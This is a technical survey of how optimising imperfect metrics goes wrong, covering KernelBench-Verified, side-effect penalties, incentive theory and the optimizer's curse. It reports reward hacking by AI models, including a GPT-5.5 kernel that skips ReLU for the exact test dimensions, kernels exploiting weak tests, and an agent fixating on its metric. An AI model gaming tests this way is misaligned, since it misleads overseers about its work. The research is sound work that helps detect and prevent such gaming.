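These results favour a restricted search space, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation. But the theorem shows only that some suitable metric exists, and the operators may have chosen a different one. A finite search space can also be too large to check, as is the set of programs that fit into a 630-line file. Restricting the space helps when few enough options remain to test the metric on them. With seven cache sizes, the operators could measure visitors' actual waiting times at each size and check whether the metric ranks all 21 pairs in the same order. Eleven settings with seven values each would give about two billion billion pairs, too many to check this way.

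Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and Laidlaw and colleagues reject it for that reason. Under it, one misordered pair makes a metric hackable, even if no optimiser would ever find that pair or the loss would be tiny. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs whose true values differ by less than some ε, which would bring the definition closer to what operators need to know. They also stress that a hackable metric may never lead to hacking in practice.

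### KernelBench-Verified

In GPU programming, a metric that looks objective can rank a worse program above a better one. A *kernel* is a small program that runs an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). *KernelBench* is a widely used set of 250 problems in which a language model must write a kernel that matches the output of PyTorch, the standard neural network library, but runs faster. Its creators wrote that progress on the benchmark "directly translates to faster practical kernels", which is a claim that the metric is valid.

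*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta, July 2026) tested the claim by giving all 250 problems to seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without any feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. A model's overall score was the geometric mean of its speedups on the problems it solved.

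One problem required a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The standard test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so none is negative. GPT-5.5's kernel returned its input unchanged if the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and otherwise ran ReLU. It passed the correctness test and recorded a speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues regard this as deliberate, because the prompt had shown the model how the benchmark generates its inputs and the shortcut applied only to the test dimensions.

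They added a hidden test suite to catch such kernels. It uses four input distributions: the original numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel that fails on any of them counts as incorrect. The negative inputs exposed the false ReLU. The scaled inputs also revealed unintentional mistakes, including a kernel that computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. That formula loses accuracy when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The kernel was accurate to within 0.0001 on the standard inputs but was off by as much as 0.236 on the larger ones.

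KernelBench's baseline was also flawed because it timed PyTorch without TF32, a mode that lets recent Nvidia GPUs multiply matrices much faster with slightly less numerical precision. A PyTorch user can enable TF32 with one line of code. A model could therefore appear to beat PyTorch just by using a mode that any practitioner would already be using.

With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's. It was still the best of the seven models, and the others ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. Zhang and colleagues also counted the problems each correction affected. They counted a problem as affected by the baseline correction if the faster PyTorch at least halved some model's speedup, and as affected by the test correction if some model's kernel passed on the standard inputs but failed on inputs from a hidden distribution.

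| Type of problem | Baseline only | Tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (100) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Chains of operations (100) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Whole neural networks (50) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All (250) | 53 (21.2%) | 29 (11.6%) | 6 (2.4%) | 162 (64.8%) |

GPT-5.5's score fell in a similar pattern. On chains of operations, the new baseline alone cut its average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

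The slow baseline explains more of the fall, but the weak tests are the greater danger to an optimiser. A slow baseline exaggerates every kernel's speedup on a given problem by the same factor, so the loop accepts some kernels it should reject but still ranks them correctly. Weak tests let a kernel that does no work reach the top of the ranking, and the more the loop searches, the more likely it is to find one.

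Some of the models' kernels are still useful despite the score of 0.88. GPT-5.5 beat the corrected baseline on 53% of the problems, and a user can keep PyTorch for the rest. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in BF16, a number format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on chains of operations. Newer systems also search over several rounds. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 1.40, 1.15 and 1.07 on the three types of problem, measured against PyTorch's own compiler. However, only 70 of the 250 problems gained more than 3%, and some of the gains come from lower numerical precision.

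Tests on four hidden input distributions missed some hacks. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. They then checked the six kernels that both models had flagged and judged four to be hacks. One computes an average over a large table but matches the rows with values that belong to the columns. On random data the wrong average is almost equal to the correct one, so the kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3 times. Another multiplies a long row of numbers and stops once the running product reaches zero. Its answers are right for ordinary numbers, but its speed depends on the product reaching zero early, and the evaluator timed it only on inputs where that happens. The hacks disappeared when the kernel-writing models wrote new kernels without seeing how the benchmark generates its inputs.

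In September, *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) described another flaw in the original benchmark. The benchmark accepts any number within a fixed distance of the correct one, 0.01 at the precision used in the paper. In one problem the correct values are all around 0.0000025, so an output of all zeros passes. One accepted kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and recorded a 283-fold speedup, which Agarwal and colleagues investigated because it is physically impossible for that operation. A second kernel recorded a plausible 1.74-fold speedup, and for two days they thought it was their best result, although its rows summed to 384 instead of 1. Neither kernel came from a process that was optimising the score.

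The benchmark's maintainers report the same problem in the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. They list kernels that do nothing and pass because the evaluator reads the kernel's result from memory that still holds the correct output, and they add that new exploits appear whenever they fix the known ones. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, argue for replacing the tests with proofs, and present formally verified kernels for all 100 single-operation problems. A proof would have stopped the false ReLU but would not have corrected the baseline.

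A fast, correct kernel may barely speed up the program that uses it. If an operation takes a share p of the running time and becomes k times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction p(1 − 1/k). Agarwal and colleagues measured a median speedup of 1.235 among their verified kernels. That saves 7.6% of the total time if the operation takes 40% of it, and 0.6% if it takes 3%. The projected saving was between 1.3% and 2.5% for language models, where highly tuned library routines already account for most of the running time, and 8.6% for a recommendation system. The benchmark score can therefore rank two kernels correctly and still be a poor guide to which problem is most worth working on.

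### Failures that an average hides

A metric that averages over many cases can improve while the result gets much worse in some of them. If a model's score rises by 0.01 in nine regions and falls by 0.08 in the tenth, the average rises by 0.001, and the optimisation loop keeps the change.

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, found this in June in a model of the world's vegetation. An AI agent had to improve the part that predicts how much land burns. The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions where little burns, so the obvious repair was a term that lowers the prediction. The agent had to use one formula for the whole world, and the same term also lowered the prediction for northern (boreal) forests, which do burn. It produced two versions:

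| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger correction | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler correction | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

A loop that compares only global scores would choose the stronger correction. In this run, a separate monitoring program passed the regional results to a second language model, which rejected the stronger correction despite its higher score, and the run accepted the gentler one.

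Srinivasan and Paragiri say that the global score ranks the two candidates in the wrong order, but the difference of 0.0007 is within the noise, and a repeat might have reversed it. It is safer to conclude that the global score could not distinguish the candidates, while the regional scores showed a large difference. They present this as one clean example and do not estimate how often such cases occur. The boreal loss matters only because the model's users need it to be accurate in each region. The two candidates would be equally good for someone who wanted only the best average score.

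An average over successes can also rise without any result improving, because the set of successes can change. When Zhang and colleagues made their accuracy requirement ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although no kernel had become faster. The share of problems solved had fallen from 99% to 83%, and the problems no longer counted were mostly ones with slow kernels. An agent that can influence which cases count could raise such an average by failing the difficult ones.

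Reporting more metrics helps only if something acts on them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a team whose agent fixated on its main metric. The team showed it secondary metrics, explained in its instructions why each one mattered, and had people check the results between runs. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and the agent never questioned the metric itself. In the fire example, a constraint that rejected any candidate losing more than 0.01 in any region would have stopped the stronger correction without a second model. Whoever writes such a constraint must decide beforehand which regions to separate and how much loss to accept in each.

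## Side effects that the metric does not record

A metric can measure exactly what its users intended and still lead to a bad result, because raising the score may use up something the metric leaves out. Suppose the website with the cache shares its machine's memory with a backup program, and the operators measure only response time. Moving a gigabyte from the backups to the cache makes the site slightly faster, so the loop keeps the change. It never gives the memory back, because that would not improve response time. Visitors wait less, but the backups take longer and eventually fail to finish.

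The harm arises because the backups share memory with the process being optimised, so taking memory from them can raise the score. If the backups ran on another machine, the loop would not affect them. Many side effects in software involve a similar trade-off. For example, a database can confirm transactions faster if it doesn't wait for the disk to store them, and a GPU program can often run faster if it uses more memory.

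### A model of an incomplete metric

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mechanism mathematically. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The goal is people's utility, U(s), which rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if its cost C(s), which also rises with every attribute, is at most zero. Each attribute has a lower bound. The metric depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

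Their first theorem is that when an optimiser raises the metric as far as it will go and settles at some state s*, every attribute missing from the metric is at its lower bound in s*. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower a missing attribute slightly without changing the score, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the metric includes. The score would rise, so s* could not have been the maximum. The argument holds for any search method.

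Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers want advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, varied content and a healthy community, but they put only the first two in the metric because the others are harder to measure. In their simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the metric includes.

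Real systems don't always meet the theorem's assumptions. Its cost function makes all the attributes compete for the same resources, but some things take no resources to preserve. The optimiser must also be able to trade one attribute for another. A tuner that sets only the size of a cache can take memory from the backups, but it cannot speed up the site by removing the password check. A coding agent with access to the whole program could do both.

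### When the loss outweighs the gain

The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. The gain in the measured attributes might be worth more than everything the optimiser gave up for it. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when it is not, using an example with two features. The true value of a state is x + y, the metric is x alone, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

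2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature requires twice the resources of the one before. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a value of about 6.64.

Suppose the optimiser starts at (3, 3), where the value is 6 and the cost is 8 + 8 = 16. It can first spend the 4 spare units on x. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y:

| y | Resources left for x | Highest x | Value x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
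| 3 | 12 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 16 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 18 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 19 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The metric improves in every row, while the value falls from 6.58 to 4.25. Giving up the last unit of y raises x by only 0.08. The optimiser still makes this change because any gain in x raises the score and the loss of y does not lower it.

An optimiser that starts at (2, 2) ends in the same place, but the value rises from 4 to about 4.25. Its operators would be right to say that the optimisation helped, but they would have done much better to stop at (4, 2), where the value was 6.

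Adding the missing feature to the metric may not help if it gets too little weight. If the metric were x + y/20, the highest score would still be at y = 0, because near y = 0 each added unit of y reduces x by about 1/19 of a unit, which is more than the 1/20 it adds to the score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to agents trained to give weight to every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which their objectives can still lead to catastrophe.

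#### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states that the cost function allows and whose utility is at least u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every utility level u. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that the cost function forbids or whose utility is below u. Their second theorem shows that, under this condition, utility ends up at or below any chosen level if the lower bound of some missing attribute is low enough. In the two-feature example, if y could fall to −10, maximising x would bring the value down to about −5.7.

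Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem describes what happens when the lower bounds are low, and they may not be. The two-feature example satisfies the condition, but an optimiser starting at (2, 2) improves the outcome because y cannot fall below zero.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, and people can surely optimise the wrong thing even when there is a limit to how bad the result can be. Neth demonstrates the exclusion by passing x + y through an S-shaped function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and maximising x still leads to the same poor corner. But every feasible state now has a utility above zero, and x and y can fall without limit, so the set of feasible states with utility above zero is not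 compact.

#### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one feature missing from the metric is above its lower bound. Together with the first theorem, this condition proves that maximising the metric does not reach the best state. The two-feature example meets the condition because y is 3.32 in the best state. But missing the best state is a weak objection to an optimiser that has improved on the baseline.

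*Actual Balance* requires that some feature missing from the metric starts above its lower bound. Every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound must also be worse than the starting state. If both conditions hold, maximising the metric must eventually make things worse than doing nothing. In the example, no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the value is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

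Operators can often judge whether Actual Balance holds without measuring anything, by asking whether the fastest possible website with no working backups would be worse than their current one. If it would, they should not let a loop trade backups for speed indefinitely.

Neither of Neth's results shows how long the optimiser can safely run. They describe the state it approaches in the long run, and Neth notes that calculating how fast it gets there would require further assumptions about its path. From (3, 3), the first steps improve the true value. An overnight run might stop during that stage, while a more capable optimiser might pass through it in an hour.

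Neth also defines two measures of the loss. The ideal loss is the best attainable value minus the value where the metric peaks, or 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.4 in the example. This is the most value that anyone should give up to be able to optimise the true value instead of the metric. The actual loss is the starting value minus the value where the metric peaks. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), which is a gain of 0.25.

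### Weak incentives in economics

Economists had studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests did not measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and so preferred a fixed salary. Economic models at the time usually considered only one task, so they could not represent the opponents' argument.

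In the multitask model, an employer pays a bonus α for each unit of measured performance, and a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the employer can measure the first task without error, or the worker does not mind risk, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose another hour of test preparation is worth 10 to a school and displaces half an hour of other teaching, which is worth 12 an hour. The best bonus is 10 − (0.5 × 12) = 4. If the other teaching is worth 20 an hour, the best bonus is zero, even though the school values the basic skills and the tests measure them perfectly.

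Holmstrom and Milgrom apply a starker version to home renovation. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some effort on these. The contractor willingly does a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't care how the effort is divided. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would put all the effort into finishing on time, so the best contract pays a fixed price.

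They cite evidence from fast-food chains, where a franchise holder typically keeps at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a similar company-owned restaurant usually receives no bonus. In the model, this difference comes from ownership. Franchise holders gain from the restaurant's long-term value, so a strong reward for sales doesn't lead them to neglect it, but a manager on the same terms might. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

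The case for weak incentives applies only partly to software. A contractor on a fixed price still does decent work, but a Bayesian tuner does nothing useful without a metric. An AI coding agent is more like the contractor, because its training gives it some good working habits that a particular metric doesn't reward. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the multitask model to such agents. They assume that an agent's effort depends partly on its evaluation and partly on its designer's real priorities, and prove that the agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits.

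Putting too little effort into an unmeasured quality can reduce total value only slightly. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers one of them, the two influences on the agent have equal weight, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality instead of the ideal 50%, and total value is 5% below the maximum. If the evaluation alone determined the agent's effort, the loss would be 29%.

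Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair needs one, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and a hundred create 5,050. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities for ten tools and 10% for a hundred. They conclude that the distortion must grow too, but lower coverage does not always make it worse, because the distortion comes from rewarding some qualities and not others. In their own model, an agent with no evaluation at all would divide its effort ideally, as the contractor on a fixed price does.

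Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. This advice on job design is easier to apply to software, where an operator can let the loop control only the parts of a system in which the metric covers everything important. An engineer would then keep control of the memory for the backups.

### Constraints and guardrail metrics

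A constraint stops the optimiser from reducing a quantity below a set level. In the two-feature example, requiring y ≥ 3 gives a final value of 6.58, close to the best possible. The optimiser will usually go all the way to the limit. With y ≥ 1, the value would end at 5.17, worse than the starting value of 6. People who set a limit should therefore choose a level they would accept permanently.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if every attribute missing from the metric stays unchanged, and the metric values the remaining attributes as people do, then any gain in the metric is an equal gain in utility. Identifying and measuring all of the missing attributes is difficult. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, observe that a complete list of constraints is hard to write for the same reason that a complete metric is. Operators can enforce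 some constraints without measuring each candidate, for instance by reserving four gigabytes for the backups where the tuner cannot reach them, but only if they have thought of the backups.

A single measurement cannot establish whether a candidate meets a constraint when the omitted quantity varies at random, as most measures of user behaviour do. Companies that test product changes on random samples of users therefore use guardrail metrics. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules at the streaming company Spotify. In one example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and minutes of podcasts are the guardrail because extra music might replace podcasts.

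Under Spotify's guardrails, a team first sets a margin, the largest fall in podcast minutes it would tolerate. The change passes only if the data show that any fall is smaller than this margin, so a change tested with too little data fails. If the team instead approved any change that showed no statistically significant fall, it could pass the test by collecting little data, because a small experiment will often miss a real fall.

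Suppose a team uses five guardrail metrics, and each has an 80% chance of passing a change that does no harm. If the results are independent, a harmless change passes all five only 33% of the time. To raise that to at least 80%, each guardrail needs a 96% chance of passing a harmless change, which requires a larger experiment. Schultzberg and colleagues show that teams must make this correction, but that they don't need to make each guardrail stricter to avoid approving harmful changes, because a change has to pass every one.

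Small losses can accumulate when an optimisation loop compares each candidate only with the latest accepted version. Twenty accepted changes that each lower podcast minutes by 1% together reduce them by 18%, although each change is within a 2% margin. Comparing each candidate with the original baseline as well would reveal the accumulated loss.

Neth considers a set of metrics better than a single one, but objects that the set can still omit something nobody can measure. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, adding a metric protects the attribute it covers, but the optimiser can still reduce attributes that no metric covers.

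### Penalties for changing the environment

Some researchers have tried to limit side effects without listing them. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward according to how much it changes its surroundings:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, b).

Here s is the state after the agent's action, b is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a strict constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. A moderate penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

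*Relative reachability* measures the difference from a baseline state as the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, so nobody has to tell the agent which objects matter. Suppose an agent could reach all ten possible arrangements of a room from the baseline. If it pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only four, the penalty is 0.6. If it pushes the box aside and can still reach nine, the penalty is 0.1.

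The choice of baseline was just as important. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in small grid worlds, one of which had a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt and a hungry person at the end. Agents penalised for differences from the starting state took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Penalising differences from what would have happened if the agent had never acted fixed this but caused another fault. In a world where a vase was about to fall off a belt, an agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put it back, because in the baseline the vase broke. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both faults.

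*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, penalises any change in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. For goals i = 1, …, n, the penalty on an action a in state s is proportional to

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the reward the agent could go on to earn if it pursued goal i from then on. The goals can be random. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, so preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve whatever people really want from the machine. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in a small grid world.

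Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers separately recorded how much it disturbed green patterns, which did not affect its score. They used only one extra goal, which they derived from random exploration using a neural network.

| Task | Reward compared with an agent without the penalty | Side effects compared with that agent |
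|---|---|---|
| Build cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The method reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered reward in only one. A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state left the green patterns more intact in two of the three tasks without random cells. In the fourth task, where cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

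Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise several objections to such penalties. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, since a driver who does nothing on a motorway will crash. A penalty on the size of a change also applies equally to good and bad changes. In their example, the controller of a chemical plant is penalised for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a reaction that makes a small amount of toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless waste.

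The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the penalty was too strong. Designers can start with a strong penalty and weaken it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

These methods are attractive because nobody has to measure the harm itself, but they need a description of the environment in which the harm would appear and a way to predict what each action will do. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside grid worlds. For a configuration tuner, the obvious substitute is to penalise the number of settings that differ from the baseline. This number is a crude guide to impact, because changing one setting can do more damage than changing fifty others.

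### Changing the metric and stopping early

A metric that leads to a bad state in the long run can still be useful for a while. At x = 4 and y = 2 in Neth's example, a small increase in x uses four times as many resources as the same increase in y. Someone who noticed this could switch the metric from x to y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resources an attribute's sensitivity. They prove that if the metric always consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the others stay fixed, optimisation converges to the best state. The proof assumes compactness and certain smooth, regularly curved utility and cost functions.

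Neth replies that people chose a metric because they lacked the measurements the method requires. To use it, they must be able to measure every attribute at some stage, hold the remaining ones constant, and know how much each contributes to true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an optimiser that can waste resources may also destroy a great deal before the next review, even if it gains almost nothing on the metric. Only switching it off at once would guarantee that this never happens. They therefore also assume that the optimiser wastes nothing and that it changes the world slowly relative to how often it is reviewed.

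Neth's own suggestion is "chill optimization", in which people construct the best metric they can, run the optimiser, and stop when things start to get worse. They then look for a better metric and try again. This requires less information, because they need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. In the two-feature example, they would stop soon after y began to fall, at a value near 6.58. The method doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, since the value may fall from the first step.

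Neth acknowledges that even the direction of change can be hard to judge. Other events can cause a decline or hide one, as when a website gains visitors for unrelated reasons while a new setting drives some of them away. Keeping a random group of users on the old version helps separate the causes, but only for effects that appear during the comparison. Operators may not learn, for example, that their backups have stopped finishing until a disk fails months after the loop took the memory, when restoring the old setting will not recover the data.

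## Stable evaluation: noise, reused tests and changing conditions

Even with a valid metric and no side effects, an optimisation loop can go wrong if a candidate's score would come out differently next time. The third premise of the argument rules this out by assuming a stable evaluation, which has three requirements:

- *Repeatability*: the same candidate gets the same score when the evaluator measures it again.
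- *Independence from earlier tests*: the score would be the same if the optimiser had not already seen many results from the same test.
- *Persistence*: the score still holds after people put the candidate to use.

The test of the website's cache could fail in all three ways. Two replays of the recorded hour might give 88 and 93 milliseconds for the same cache size. After hundreds of replays, the chosen settings might suit that hour of traffic better than other hours. Next month's visitors might also behave differently from those in the recording.

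### Noise and the optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a program, none of which affects its speed. The evaluator's measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 5%, so about two thirds of the results fall within 5% of the true speed. The errors average out to zero, but the loop keeps the highest score, which will typically show a gain of about 12.5%.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because they tend to pick options whose errors happened to be positive. If n options are equally good and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the chosen option is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations for three options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If the errors have a standard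 deviation of 5%, the average overestimate for a hundred options is 2.51 × 5% ≈ 12.5%.

The proof also covers options that differ in value. Let w be the winner, the option with the highest score, and let t be the option that is truly best. As before, M is the score and G the real value. Then

M(w) − G(w) ≥ M(w) − G(t) ≥ M(t) − G(t).

The first step holds because no option is worth more than t, and the second because no option scores higher than w. The last expression averages zero because the scores are unbiased, so the winner's overestimate averages at least zero.

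Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, but by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of noise apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

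Averaging several runs of each candidate reduces the noise by the square root of the number of runs. For equal candidates and noise of 5%, the winner's expected apparent gain is:

| Candidates | One run each | Average of 4 runs each | Average of 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 8.1% | 3.2% |

Re-testing only the winner takes fewer runs. If the operators measure the winning candidate again and ignore its original score, the expected result is the true gain, which here is zero. One re-test could still be wrong by 5% or more, but averaging 25 reduces the standard error to 1%, and the whole procedure takes 125 runs instead of 2,500. This works only if the operators don't use the re-tests to choose again. If they re-test ten equal finalists once each and report the best result, they will again see a false gain, 7.7% on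 average.

Noise also affects a keep-or-revert loop while it runs. Among equal candidates, the nth one tested has a 1/n chance of scoring highest so far, so a loop that tries 100 worthless changes will record about four improvements over the baseline. Each lucky score then becomes the score that later changes must beat. If the current version has a recorded gain of 12.5% but a real gain of zero, a change that truly adds 5% has a 7% chance of beating it in a single run.

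Measuring the current version again alongside each new candidate removes this obstacle. It also cancels some of the noise, because a busy machine slows both versions. Smith and Winkler expect less disappointment when the estimates share their errors. If the evaluator itself uses randomness, as network simulators do, operators can give both versions the same random inputs.

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each score with what people expected beforehand. Suppose the true gains from changes of this sort are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2%. A measured gain of 12.5% then implies an expected true gain of

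12.5% × 2² / (2² + 5²) ≈ 1.7%.

In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks where people are supposed to get these probabilities. A team that has re-tested hundreds of earlier changes can estimate them from its records, but a team starting a new project has to guess.

### Measurement bias

Averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same on every run. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, found such errors in a routine test of whether the gcc compiler's O3 setting produces faster programs than its O2 setting. They measured 12 C programs from a standard benchmark suite and varied two details that should not matter. One was the link order, the order in which the build process joins a program's compiled files. The other was the size of the environment variables, text settings that a Unix system passes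 to every program. They changed this size by lengthening a variable that the program never used.

Either link order or the size of the environment variables could reverse the conclusion about whether O3 made a program faster. For perlbench, changing the link order could turn an apparent 7% slowdown into an 8% speedup. For lbm, changing the environment size moved the result from 12% slower to 9% faster. On the main test machine, link order could reverse the conclusion for five of the 12 programs and environment size for four. The effects were usually smaller than those in the perlbench and lbm examples. The median spread from link order was 2% on that machine and 8% on an older one.

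These results agreed closely across five runs in the same setup, so a researcher who only repeated the measurement would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

Both details change where a program's code and data sit in memory, and processors handle some positions faster than others. The environment variables come before the stack, which holds a program's local variables, so a longer environment shifts the stack. When Mytkowicz and colleagues fixed the stack's starting address, environment size stopped affecting the comparison for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment elsewhere in memory.

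An AI agent that edits code can shift the memory layout in the same way. A useless edit may then score as an improvement because the new layout made the program faster. That speedup is real on the test machine, but the next edit may remove it, and it may not appear on other machines. The link order that made perlbench fastest on one of the two machines was not the fastest on the other. Differences between machines can be much larger than this. Database researchers working at a bank found that performance varied fourfold on its servers.

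Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend varying the setup deliberately. They ran perlbench in all 484 combinations of 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes, and found that compiling with O3 made it 0.7% faster on average, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. This method averages out only the details that somebody thought to vary. Adding more benchmark programs was not enough, because the average speedup over all 12 still differed by up to 7% between setups. They also reviewed 88 recent experimental papers, which claimed a median speedup of 10%, and found that none dealt with measurement bias satisfactorily.

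### Random and systematic errors in the evaluator

Evaluators that mark answers right or wrong also make mistakes. If the errors are random, every wrong answer has the same chance of being marked right, and every right answer has the same chance of being marked wrong. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, so an optimiser can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a verifier decides which of a language model's answers earn a reward. The researchers used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect verifier is easy to write, and then added faults to it. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with each faulty verifier and tested them on 500 new sums:

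| Verifier used in training | Qwen: correct answers | OLMo: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No faults | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
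| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

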